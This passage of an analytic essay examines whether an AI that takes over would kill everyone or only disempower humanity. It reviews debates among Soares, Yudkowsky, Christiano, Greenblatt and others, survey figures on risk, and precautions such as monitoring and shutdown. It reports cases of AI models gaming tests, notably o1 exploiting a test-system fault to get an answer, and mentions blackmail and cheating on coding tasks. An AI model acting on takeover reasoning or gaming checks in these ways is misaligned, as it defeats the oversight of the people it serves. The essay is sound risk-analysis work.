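In this argument the mistake runs the other way, from harm to people to the prospects of the AI:

1. It would be extremely hard for an AI to kill every human.
2. So an AI is unlikely to do it.
3. So an AI takeover is unlikely.

Step 3 follows only if taking over requires killing everyone. None of the four conquests described earlier required anything of the kind.

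The best evidence for step 1 is a study by RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, explains how he, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways in which an AI could cause extinction. They considered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change:

| Method | What the team found |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. They would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. |
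| Disease | A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet unlivable. |

Human extinction would be difficult to cause, but the results are less comforting than that suggests. The team found two methods that might work. Even if a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people, the study would count the outcome as survival, because more than 800,000 people would still be alive and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

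Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. He doesn't claim that a takeover is unlikely. In Scientific American, he lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people.

A takeover doesn't require all four. An AI could seize power without wanting to cause extinction and while it still depended on human workers. Once in control, it would find the rest of the list easier, because it would already have the physical systems, would no longer need to hide, and could spend decades learning to manage without people.

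The claim that an AI would need the goal of extinction also applies only to the methods that RAND studied, none of which Vermeer says could happen by accident. An industrial expansion that boiled the oceans could kill everyone without the AI having that goal.

Critics of the study point to the Netherlands in 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of nine million surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, not counting those killed in the fighting before the raid. The surrender was quick, but the occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

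#### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

AI Impacts, a research group, makes a different case against sudden extermination, in response to Yudkowsky's warning that a conflict with a powerful AI could end with everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If that happened today, nobody would be left to repair the power grid. The AI's chips would wear out in about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains there is. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it on the job.

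The AI could try to learn these skills first, but it would have to test them in real factories to be sure it had them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip-making more easily than one lying about its aims. Robots with perfect hands would help, but the AI would still need to know how to use them.

A commenter complained that the argument overlooks obvious ways around these problems. For instance, an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest might have spares for 50 years, if stored chips didn't deteriorate. It would still need electricity, but far less.

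Still, needing skilled human workers gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason not to kill everyone before it can look after itself, but a much weaker reason not to take over. AI Impacts argues that to enslave or persuade these workers, the AI would have to win over a great many people in different countries. That would be hard for an AI in hiding, but one that already controlled the world's weapons and food could order them to work.

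The argument doesn't show that everyone would be safe, even before the AI can manage without people. The AI would need the engineers, the miners and the people who feed them, but it might have no use for billions of others. After a takeover, it could also practise making chips openly, with the engineers there to correct its mistakes.

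## How to check arguments that everyone would die

The shortest argument for extinction starts from the same claim as one of the hopeful arguments:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI could defeat humanity at almost no cost to itself.
2. So it would kill everyone.

Optimists and pessimists both reason from step 1 without considering what the AI wants. Optimists conclude that it would have no need to kill people, and pessimists conclude that it would have no reason to avoid killing them.

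The missing step is the earlier comparison between two shares of everything the AI could ever get: what it would gain by killing everyone, g, and the most it would give up to keep people alive for any reason, m. The AI kills everyone if g is greater than m. An AI with no reason of any kind to keep people alive has an m of zero, and one that wants them dead has a negative m. The conflict cost appears nowhere in this comparison, because an AI in power has already paid it. (While the fighting lasts, g also includes any improvement in the AI's chance of winning.)

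### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI that cared nothing for people or any other sentient life would have several reasons to kill us rather than leave us alone.

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hadn't checked the figure in years. The extra energy would let the AI think, design and launch probes a little sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

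By that figure, all life on Earth contains about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in ten days. The Sun gives off that much energy in roughly 0.4 milliseconds. A completely indifferent AI would still burn a forest for fuel if the forest contained more energy than the AI would use up in collecting it, because the AI can take energy from both the forest and the Sun.

The AI could also kill everyone without touching anything on Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors or took the Sun apart, Earth would freeze.

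Soares's third reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The second AI could threaten the first even if humanity alone did not, and killing people would be easier than guarding against a rival AI.

He also doesn't expect the AI to keep people as trading partners. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and cows may become much rarer once laboratories can grow meat. An AI that could rearrange atoms well enough would gain more by turning a person into something else than by trading with them.

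Any one of these reasons would be enough if m is zero, because even a gain of a trillionth would then be a reason to kill. Pointing out how small the gain is therefore doesn't rebut the argument. Its weakest step is from "doesn't care about people" to "has no reason to keep them". Carl Shulman noted in the discussion that an indifferent AI might still want people for trade or science, or worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Since the AI would gain so little from killing people, even a weak practical reason could be enough for it to spare them.

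Soares's conclusion applies only to an AI completely indifferent to us. He added a note to the essay to make this clearer, and told commenters several times that the essay doesn't establish that we will probably all die. That conclusion also requires the claim that AIs are unlikely to care about us at all.

He defends this second claim only briefly. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and thinks its values through, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, which is getting an AI to want what its makers intend. He refers readers to two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very clever AI won't become kind just by being clever. The second, the fragility of value, is that leaving out one important part of human values could ruin the result. For example, an AI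 that valued everything people value except novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever.

### Is slight concern likely?

Paul Christiano replied that Soares had skipped the most important question, whether AIs would care about people even slightly. An AI would gain so little from killing people that even a tiny preference for keeping them alive would lead it to spare them. A writer who predicts extinction therefore has to show that AIs won't have that preference.

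Christiano thinks AIs will quite possibly care at least slightly about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and knows of no intelligent system that could be relied on not to care at all. He could see the chance of slight concern being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

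This doesn't directly contradict the claim that slight concern is almost as hard to achieve as alignment. A fair coin lands heads half the time, even though it's very hard to make it do so on purpose. Developers who want an aligned AI have to produce a particular set of aims reliably, whereas Christiano's argument requires only that one helpful preference turn up by chance among many. Even if Soares's claim is true, extinction is likely only if such a preference also rarely arises by accident.

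A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that very few of all possible minds would respect the wishes of existing beings. If AIs had a decent chance of doing so, the reader said, alignment would be 90 per cent solved, and developers would only have to strengthen the respect that was already there.

Greenblatt answered that humans give some weight to the wishes of other beings, even though the target is just as small for them. The reader objected that this generalised from a single example. Another commenter replied that developers are deliberately trying to make something like a human mind, rather than picking at random from all possible minds.

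One example can't show that concern for weaker beings is common, but it makes it hard to be confident that such concern almost never arises. An argument for near-certain extinction depends on that confidence. Christiano's examples are also limited evidence, because they show what humans do with spare resources, not what a trained AI would do.

### What would slight concern preserve?

Soares has another answer, which doesn't depend on AIs being indifferent. He told Christiano it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But the AI might satisfy this preference by building an improved version of humanity, and Soares counts that as killing us. He thinks people who set out to preserve nature might similarly change it to suit human tastes if they had the power to end the suffering of wild animals.

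In reply to Greenblatt, Soares argued more generally that an AI's other preferences would probably distort a weak preference about humans, and that something other than the people now alive would probably satisfy that preference better.

This works well against an AI that likes having humans around the way a collector likes having butterflies, but less well against one that respects boundaries. One commenter on Soares's essay thinks AIs trained on human culture may well learn to leave existing beings alone. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it wouldn't harm the ones already here, and replacing them with a better version wouldn't satisfy it.

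Greenblatt gives a similar example in which humans find aliens who want to keep living on their own planet. He doubts that humans would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. A sceptic responded with the example of a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to die, along with their children, and have their world turned into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force.

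The sceptic's example shows that respect for others can give way when their wishes seem terrible enough. But the humans in it would be stopping the aliens from dying. The aliens would lose control of their future but survive, so if AIs treated us the same way, we would be disempowered but not extinct.

#### Payment by others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because someone gave it something in return. Greenblatt relies on this more than on the AI's own concern for people, by about 60 to 40. The reward could come from aliens whom the AI meets later and who would like humanity to survive. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do in return for a favour, and act on it.

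Christiano describes a related possibility, in which a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs could run simulations where an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, then reward the AI if it treats them kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is in such a test, and that the reward would be worth a hundredth of everything. Sparing people is then worth, on average, a hundred-millionth of everything to it, ten times the billionth it might gain by killing them.

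One of Greenblatt's readers suggests that other buyers might pay more for a perfect frozen copy of humanity than for a living one that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored copies of people to aliens, but doubts that this is more likely than not. He also points out that most versions of this scenario involve a step that people would normally call death. If a scan of your brain is first run in an alien zoo a billion years from now, it's at best unclear whether you survived.

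In the same discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough on their own at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give them a sufficient reason at about 75 per cent, if they care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 per cent.

Without trade it is only 35 per cent, so most of this hope rests on the strangest part of the argument.

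### A little sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development are optimistic for a simpler reason. They say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to refute this claim.

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune that Yudkowsky attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that much just because he can afford it. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and he could spend it on far more things than that.

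By Christiano's figures, the same share of humanity's resources is about $45,000 a year, and people spend more than that on many animals they have no use for. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Both men think the outcome depends on what the AI wants, but they disagree about how likely it is to want people alive.

Yudkowsky also illustrates the limits of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. Freedonia saves an hour by trading, even though it is better at making both. But if taking Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, it would do better to take the land.

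The argument about sunlight works only if at least one AI wants nearly all of it. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs to be persistent. For example, in a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. It found a fault in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy print the answer. Yudkowsky says that an AI that went off to live in the woods with one solar panel would be a commercial failure, and that its makers would build another AI.

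He adds that if an AI ends up with a hundred different aims, more energy will probably always help with at least one of them. That is plausible, but an AI with a hundred aims also has a hundred chances to care slightly about people. It is more likely to want energy than to care about people, since almost any ambitious aim could use more energy and only a few would protect humans. Still, the messier an AI's aims are, the harder it is to be sure that none of them concerns us.

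### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they name two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The first point is a reason to think that g is above zero, and the second is a reason to think that m is not above zero.

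*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* discusses how few resources an AI would need to spare humans. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house at almost no expense, but you probably don't, because you have no reason to. Most people don't feed the nearest anthill either.

They also argue that leaving Earth its sunlight would take more work than you'd expect from the small share of the Sun's light that Earth receives. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster than it does, so a gap between them wouldn't naturally stay in front of the planet. The collectors would also give off heat, which could cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

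Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI won't provide the 800 gigawatts needed to keep everyone alive unless it cares about that outcome, or its consequences, more than anything else it could do with the power. A reader of Greenblatt's notes explains the reasoning with the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. That person just buys peaches, rather than buying apples one per cent of the time.

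Greenblatt thinks concern for others often works differently. Even fairly utilitarian people, who try to do the most good overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. They care about the people already here, rather than seeing them as just one possible use of the available matter. If an AI cared about us in that way, it could fail the book's test and still spare us.

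#### Seven ways to care a little

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They give seven examples of how this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart and grants them limited wishes, with which most of them ruin their minds or lives.
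- It builds a small world that satisfies people's cruelty and spite as well as their love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever.
- It lets people change, but steers them towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It turns people into software and leaves them alone, and the first to master the system rule the rest until the stars die out.

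The authors offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they don't expect an AI to care even this much. But only the first clearly ends with everyone dead. The worms' paradise might have no room for humans, and whether the software counts as survival depends on one's view of uploading. In the other four, people live on in bad conditions or under an AI's control.

The list is a good argument that slight concern wouldn't give people a good future, but a much weaker argument that everyone would die. A reader who finds it convincing should think disempowerment and suffering are more likely, but not necessarily extinction.

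Soares's wide definition of death hides some of this difference. He said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". Shulman had objected in 2023 that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that it is misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die if there is a good chance they would live. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because every plausible future he sees for humanity includes something he would call death.

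### What the book's critics found

The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates two of the book's premises. The first is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The second is that it would almost surely want something that would destroy us as a side effect, for example by using up the oxygen or producing enormous waste heat.

The reviewer finds the first premise convincing, and compares humans trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies from their parents. The comparison illustrates the AI's abilities well, but it also shows why the second premise needs its own defence. Parents can defeat a five-year-old whenever they like, so the child is safe because of what the parents want. The reviewer was uncertain before reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants so that it doesn't kill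 us, and was still uncertain afterwards.

Lawfare objects that the risk of extinction depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI exists. This list leaves out whether an AI that had overthrown humanity would then keep people alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers that question and forecasts a milder outcome, in which people lose power but survive and can live well. That forecast also depends on the AIs' motives, since they would need to value human welfare at least slightly.

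#### Evidence about motives

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the claim that trained AIs will have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence for it, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are all human failings, and that they fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

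This weakens the argument that an AI would be totally indifferent to people, because an AI with humanlike drives would probably care about them in some way. It's less reassuring about survival, because human drives have also led to genocide. If the critics are right, a misaligned AI is more likely to be slightly kind, but also more likely to be hostile.

Barnett and his co-authors also point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so the systems' friendly words are weak evidence of what they want. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. Nobody can rule out poisoning, but it isn't plausible without specific evidence.

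But the colleague already has the opportunity to poison people. In his sunlight essay, Yudkowsky says we can't infer that someone doesn't want to rule the universe if nobody has ever offered it to them. Good behaviour by today's AIs is some evidence about their motives, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable AI would do if it could take over.

#### A dispute over 2.6 per cent

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends the book against a philosophy blogger who estimated a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger's figure comes from multiplying five probabilities:

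| Step towards catastrophe | Probability, given the earlier steps |
| --- | --- |
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Better methods fail too | 30% |
| Nobody stops them after a near miss | 40% |
| They are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Harms objects that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The method can exaggerate danger just as easily. If we guess that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance that it dies out within the century is 63 per cent. He adds that the five steps leave out other routes to disaster, such as someone using an obedient AI to commit mass murder.

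The estimate also leaves out a step. Its fifth and last step is that the AIs can defeat humanity, and there is no sixth for whether they then kill everyone. Harms describes the 2.6 per cent as covering both futures in which people die and futures in which they only lose their power. The blogger is an optimist by the standards of this debate, but calling the whole figure a chance of extinction assumes, as the pessimists' argument does, that an AI able to defeat humanity would kill everyone.

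### One war, three motives

Suppose an AI is certain to win a war, doesn't need to kill anyone to win, and would lose 1 per cent of the prize in the fighting. It expects to get 10 per cent of the prize if it stays peaceful and 99 per cent if it goes to war, so it takes over. Once it is in power, killing everyone would gain it another billionth of the prize.

Here are three versions of this AI, which differ only in their motives:

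| Motive | Most it would give up to keep people alive | What happens after it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | It builds as fast as it can, and everyone dies as a by-product. |
| Slight | A millionth | It gives up the billionth. People live, but have no power. |
| Hostile | Less than nothing, as it would give up a millionth to have them dead | It hunts down everyone, including people its factories would have missed. |

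The indifferent AI and the hostile one both cause extinction, but different things could prevent it in each case. If aliens offered either AI two billionths of the prize to keep people alive, the indifferent AI would accept, because that is twice what it would gain by killing them. The hostile AI would refuse, because it wants people dead five hundred times as much as it wants that share.

Even an AI that cares slightly about humans could let everyone die if it were racing a rival, because a delay could make it lose far more than a millionth of what it stood to gain.

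If the loss from war in the original example rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, war still leaves the AI with five times what it would get peacefully. All three versions of the AI therefore still take over, and each then treats people as it did when the loss was 1 per cent. If the loss is 95 per cent, war leaves the AI with half of what it would get peacefully, so none of the versions attacks. People are then safe even from the version that wants them dead, as long as war would do it that much damage.

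## What the distinction changes in forecasts and precautions

Many people who worry about AI give a single number for the risk, called p(doom). As Axios points out, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Before using such a number, we need to know how much of it is the risk of extinction and how much is the risk of people surviving but losing control.

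### Splitting a single figure

If every catastrophe a forecaster has in mind begins with a takeover, two estimates are enough:

- chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance of extinction given takeover
- chance of surviving without power = chance of takeover × chance that humanity survives it

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. If we use Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, there is about a 9 per cent chance of a takeover that causes extinction and a 26 per cent chance of one that humanity survives but without power. Greenblatt expects about a third of humanity to die even when a takeover doesn't cause extinction.

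A complete split would also include catastrophes without a takeover, such as a gradual loss of influence or mass murder by people with obedient AIs. It would leave out cases where survivors later regain power.

Now take two forecasters who both say 20 per cent:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 18% | 2% |
| Survival without power | 2% | 18% |
| Extinction given takeover | 90% | 10% |
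| Expected share of people who die, if only extinction kills | 18% | 2% |
| The same, if other takeovers kill 35% of people | 18.7% | 8.3% |

On the simplest reading, A expects nine times as many deaths as B. If takeovers without extinction are also deadly, A expects a little over twice as many.

Suppose researchers find a way to make AIs care slightly about people, and this halves the chance of extinction given takeover. A's chance of extinction falls from 18 to 9 per cent, and B's falls from 2 to 1. By A's estimate, the discovery saves hundreds of millions of lives on average. Yet both forecasters still put p(doom) at 20 per cent, because the people who would have died now live on without power, which still counts as doom. If the researchers had instead halved the chance of takeover, both forecasters' p(doom) would have fallen to 10 per cent.

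If a forecaster uses "doom" only for extinction, readers can't work out the chance of takeover without knowing how likely a takeover is to cause extinction. A 20 per cent chance of extinction implies an 80 per cent chance of takeover if one takeover in four causes extinction, but only about 22 per cent if nine in ten do.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the "doom" figures of well-known people side by side, while warning that their definitions differ. It lists Paul Christiano's as 46 per cent, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die within those ten years at 20 per cent. A reader who takes the 46 per cent as a forecast of most people dying will therefore more than double his estimate.

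### What "x-risk" leaves open

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean extinction caused by AI. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut its probability by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population.

That works for extinction, but "x-risk" is short for "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines to also include anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of intelligent life from Earth. If the 0.1 per cent came entirely from futures in which people survive comfortably but never reach other stars, preventing those futures would save no lives.

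Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, pointed out in July 2025 that the gap between the two meanings can be enormous. Suppose AIs leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but Nesov counts it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone could therefore put p(doom) at 20 per cent and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90 per cent, with futures like this one making up the 70-point difference.

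Nesov worries that people defend a low p(doom), which is fairly easy to do, and leave their audience thinking that existential risk is low too. People can also mislead in the other direction by announcing a very high p(doom) while privately putting the chance of extinction at only 50 per cent.

Readers raised two good objections. One was that most people now use "x-risk" to mean extinction, whatever Bostrom intended, so a speaker who does the same isn't hiding anything. The other was that Bostrom's definition is about the future of intelligent life *from Earth*, which could include AIs. If the AIs did something wonderful with the other galaxies, humanity would have lost control of its future without any existential catastrophe. Neither objection undermines Nesov's practical advice that forecasters should say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is, as well as extinction.

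News reports can blur the same distinction. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but just below it the article quotes Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could well end in extinction but need not. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives a figure for everyone dying, but "could" might mean either that AI will be able to kill everyone or that it will do so.

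### What "disempowerment" leaves open

Leonard Dung's paper argues that AI will lead to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction ...". Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers both the future he expects, in which people have a tiny share of the world's income but live well, and one in which they are poor and oppressed forever. He considers the first acceptable and the second much worse and less likely. He criticized the paper for showing that something in this broad range could happen and then implying that it would be bad.

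Dung agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he mostly meant oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only one of his four premises: that taking power from humanity is useful for so many goals that a misaligned AI would try to do it.

But a lot depends on Dung's premise, which supports the forecast that people will lose control better than the forecast that they will live in misery. An AI that wants more computers has a reason to take control of the world's power stations. It needs another reason to keep people poor, such as wanting their land or caring too little to leave them any.

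The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, offers a better vocabulary. He starts from two ideas of power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power *to* is the ability to do things yourself. A good basketball coach has power over the players, who agree to it and become better at the game, so power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales then separates three losses:

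- **Domination:** AIs have illegitimate power over people. They might use it or merely hold it in reserve.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build a good life.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In Barnett's comfortable future, humanity may be disenfranchised, but people are not incapacitated. AIs could probably dominate them, though they might never do so. In the oppressive future, people are disenfranchised, incapacitated and dominated. Disempowerment, as defined at the start, is close to permanent disenfranchisement, so we can't tell from a forecast of disempowerment whether people could still live well.

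Bales also shows how disenfranchisement could lead to extinction. People who care whether humanity survives now make many of the important decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection. One of Barnett's critics described a scenario in which, even after a peaceful takeover, the AIs decide that humans use too many resources, lawfully reduce their rights, and cull them until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve.

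This doesn't make the worst outcomes likely. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

### What surveys ask

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines the two outcomes in one question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version, and their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent.

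Forecaster A and forecaster B would both have answered 20, so we can't infer from the survey's result whether researchers expect a massacre or a loss of control. It is a mistake to report the 5 per cent as the chance that AI will kill everyone.

Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave the combined outcome a chance of more than 10 per cent, depending on small changes in the question's wording, according to the paper's text as quoted by IFLScience. A separate question asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, and 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. The two questions differ in other ways besides the mention of disempowerment, so we can't measure the effect of including it by subtracting one figure from the other.

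Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead that the question's framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. Splitting the question in two wouldn't answer that objection and might make the problem worse, since respondents would then have to consider two catastrophes.

The 2023 survey is still the latest in the series with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, whose results AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes as "coming soon". Meanwhile other researchers have reused the question:

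| Who answered | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard, before it began | Published in 2026 | Median between 40 and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models from 33 developers | Published in November 2026 | About 10% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk and answered a question that included an extra phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded. The language models' answers come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). These answers are weak evidence about the future, because the models learned from text that includes human forecasts. The models also had to name the most likely cause, such as losing control of AI, but we can't infer from the cause of a catastrophe whether anyone would survive it.

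Comments from another survey show that the answer to a combined question can obscure which outcome a respondent expects and what they count as disempowerment. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. A third wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around.

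It would be better to ask about each outcome separately, but the median answers might not add up to the median total. Suppose three people divide their figures as follows:

| | Extinction | Survival without power | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Ben | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Cara | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 10% |

Adding the two separate medians gives 5 per cent, half the median total. The two separate means do add up to the mean total, so a survey that splits the question should publish means as well as medians.

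Forecasters will still disagree when the questions are asked separately. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, had a separate question about extinction from AI by 2100. Even excluding the seven people who answered zero, the answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

### Sorting precautions by what they change

A precaution can make takeover less attractive to an AI, less likely to succeed or less deadly. Few do only one of these.

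| Precaution | What it mainly improves | What it could make worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatening to retaliate | Raises the conflict cost | Adds to the deaths if people carry out the threat |
| Monitoring AIs and being able to shut them down | Lowers the AI's chance of success | Gives the AI more reason to escape |
| Paying AIs or giving them legal rights | Makes compliance more valuable | Gives the AI resources for a takeover |
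| Building shelters | Lowers harm to humans | May make leaders readier to risk a war |
| Defending against pandemics | Lowers harm, and sometimes the AI's chance of success | May push the AI towards another weapon |
| Training AIs to care about people | Strengthens the motive to spare | Could leave an AI with a distorted version of that concern |

#### Pandemic defences

The effect of a pandemic defence depends on how powerful the AI is. In the earlier example of one AI at three levels of capability, the AI would attack when it was near parity with humans if it didn't mind killing, because a war with mass killing was worth 50 per cent of the prize to it and peace only 40 per cent.

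Suppose the mass killing depends on a virus, and vaccines and air filters make the virus useless. Before the AI is clearly superior, these defences reduce the value of war to only 30 per cent, so the AI does not attack and no takeover occurs. Once the AI is clearly superior, the same defences lower its chance of winning only from 96 to 95 per cent. It attacks anyway, but it has no reason to release the virus, so the defences still prevent the mass killing.

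#### Shelters

Shelters would help most during the fighting, or after a failed takeover attempt. They would do much less against an AI that had already won and was boiling the oceans. Of the 24 points of extinction risk that Greenblatt adds up, 5 come from the takeover itself, so even perfect shelters that removed all 5 would leave 19.

Shelters would also do little to prevent disempowerment, which may not begin with a disaster. To guard against it, people need to keep real authority over AI systems and have working replacements for them.

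#### Threats

Suppose an AI would get 40 per cent of the prize without fighting. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. War is worth 50 per cent to it, so it attacks. If people threaten to blow up power stations and chip factories worth another 15 per cent of the prize if it attacks, and the AI believes them, war is worth only 35 per cent and it keeps the peace.

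But the threat may fail. The AI might think people are bluffing, or a war might start by mistake, and people would then have to destroy things they also need. Suppose that without the threat there is a 20 per cent chance of a war that would kill a billion people, or 200 million deaths on average. Carrying out the threat would cut the power to hospitals and water pumps and kill another 500 million.

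| Chance of war with the threat in place | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 75 million |
| 13.3% | 200 million |
| 15% | 225 million |

The threat saves lives only if it cuts the chance of war by more than a third. At 15 per cent, it makes war less likely, but more people still die on average. People could improve these figures by choosing targets that the AI needs and they don't, though such targets may be hard to find while both sides depend on the same electricity.

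The same grid may power the computers used to watch for rogue AIs. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery may rely on shared institutions and infrastructure, so a measure that sacrifices one could weaken the other.

#### Payments and rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs basic legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that could lawfully earn and keep wealth would have more to lose by breaking the law.

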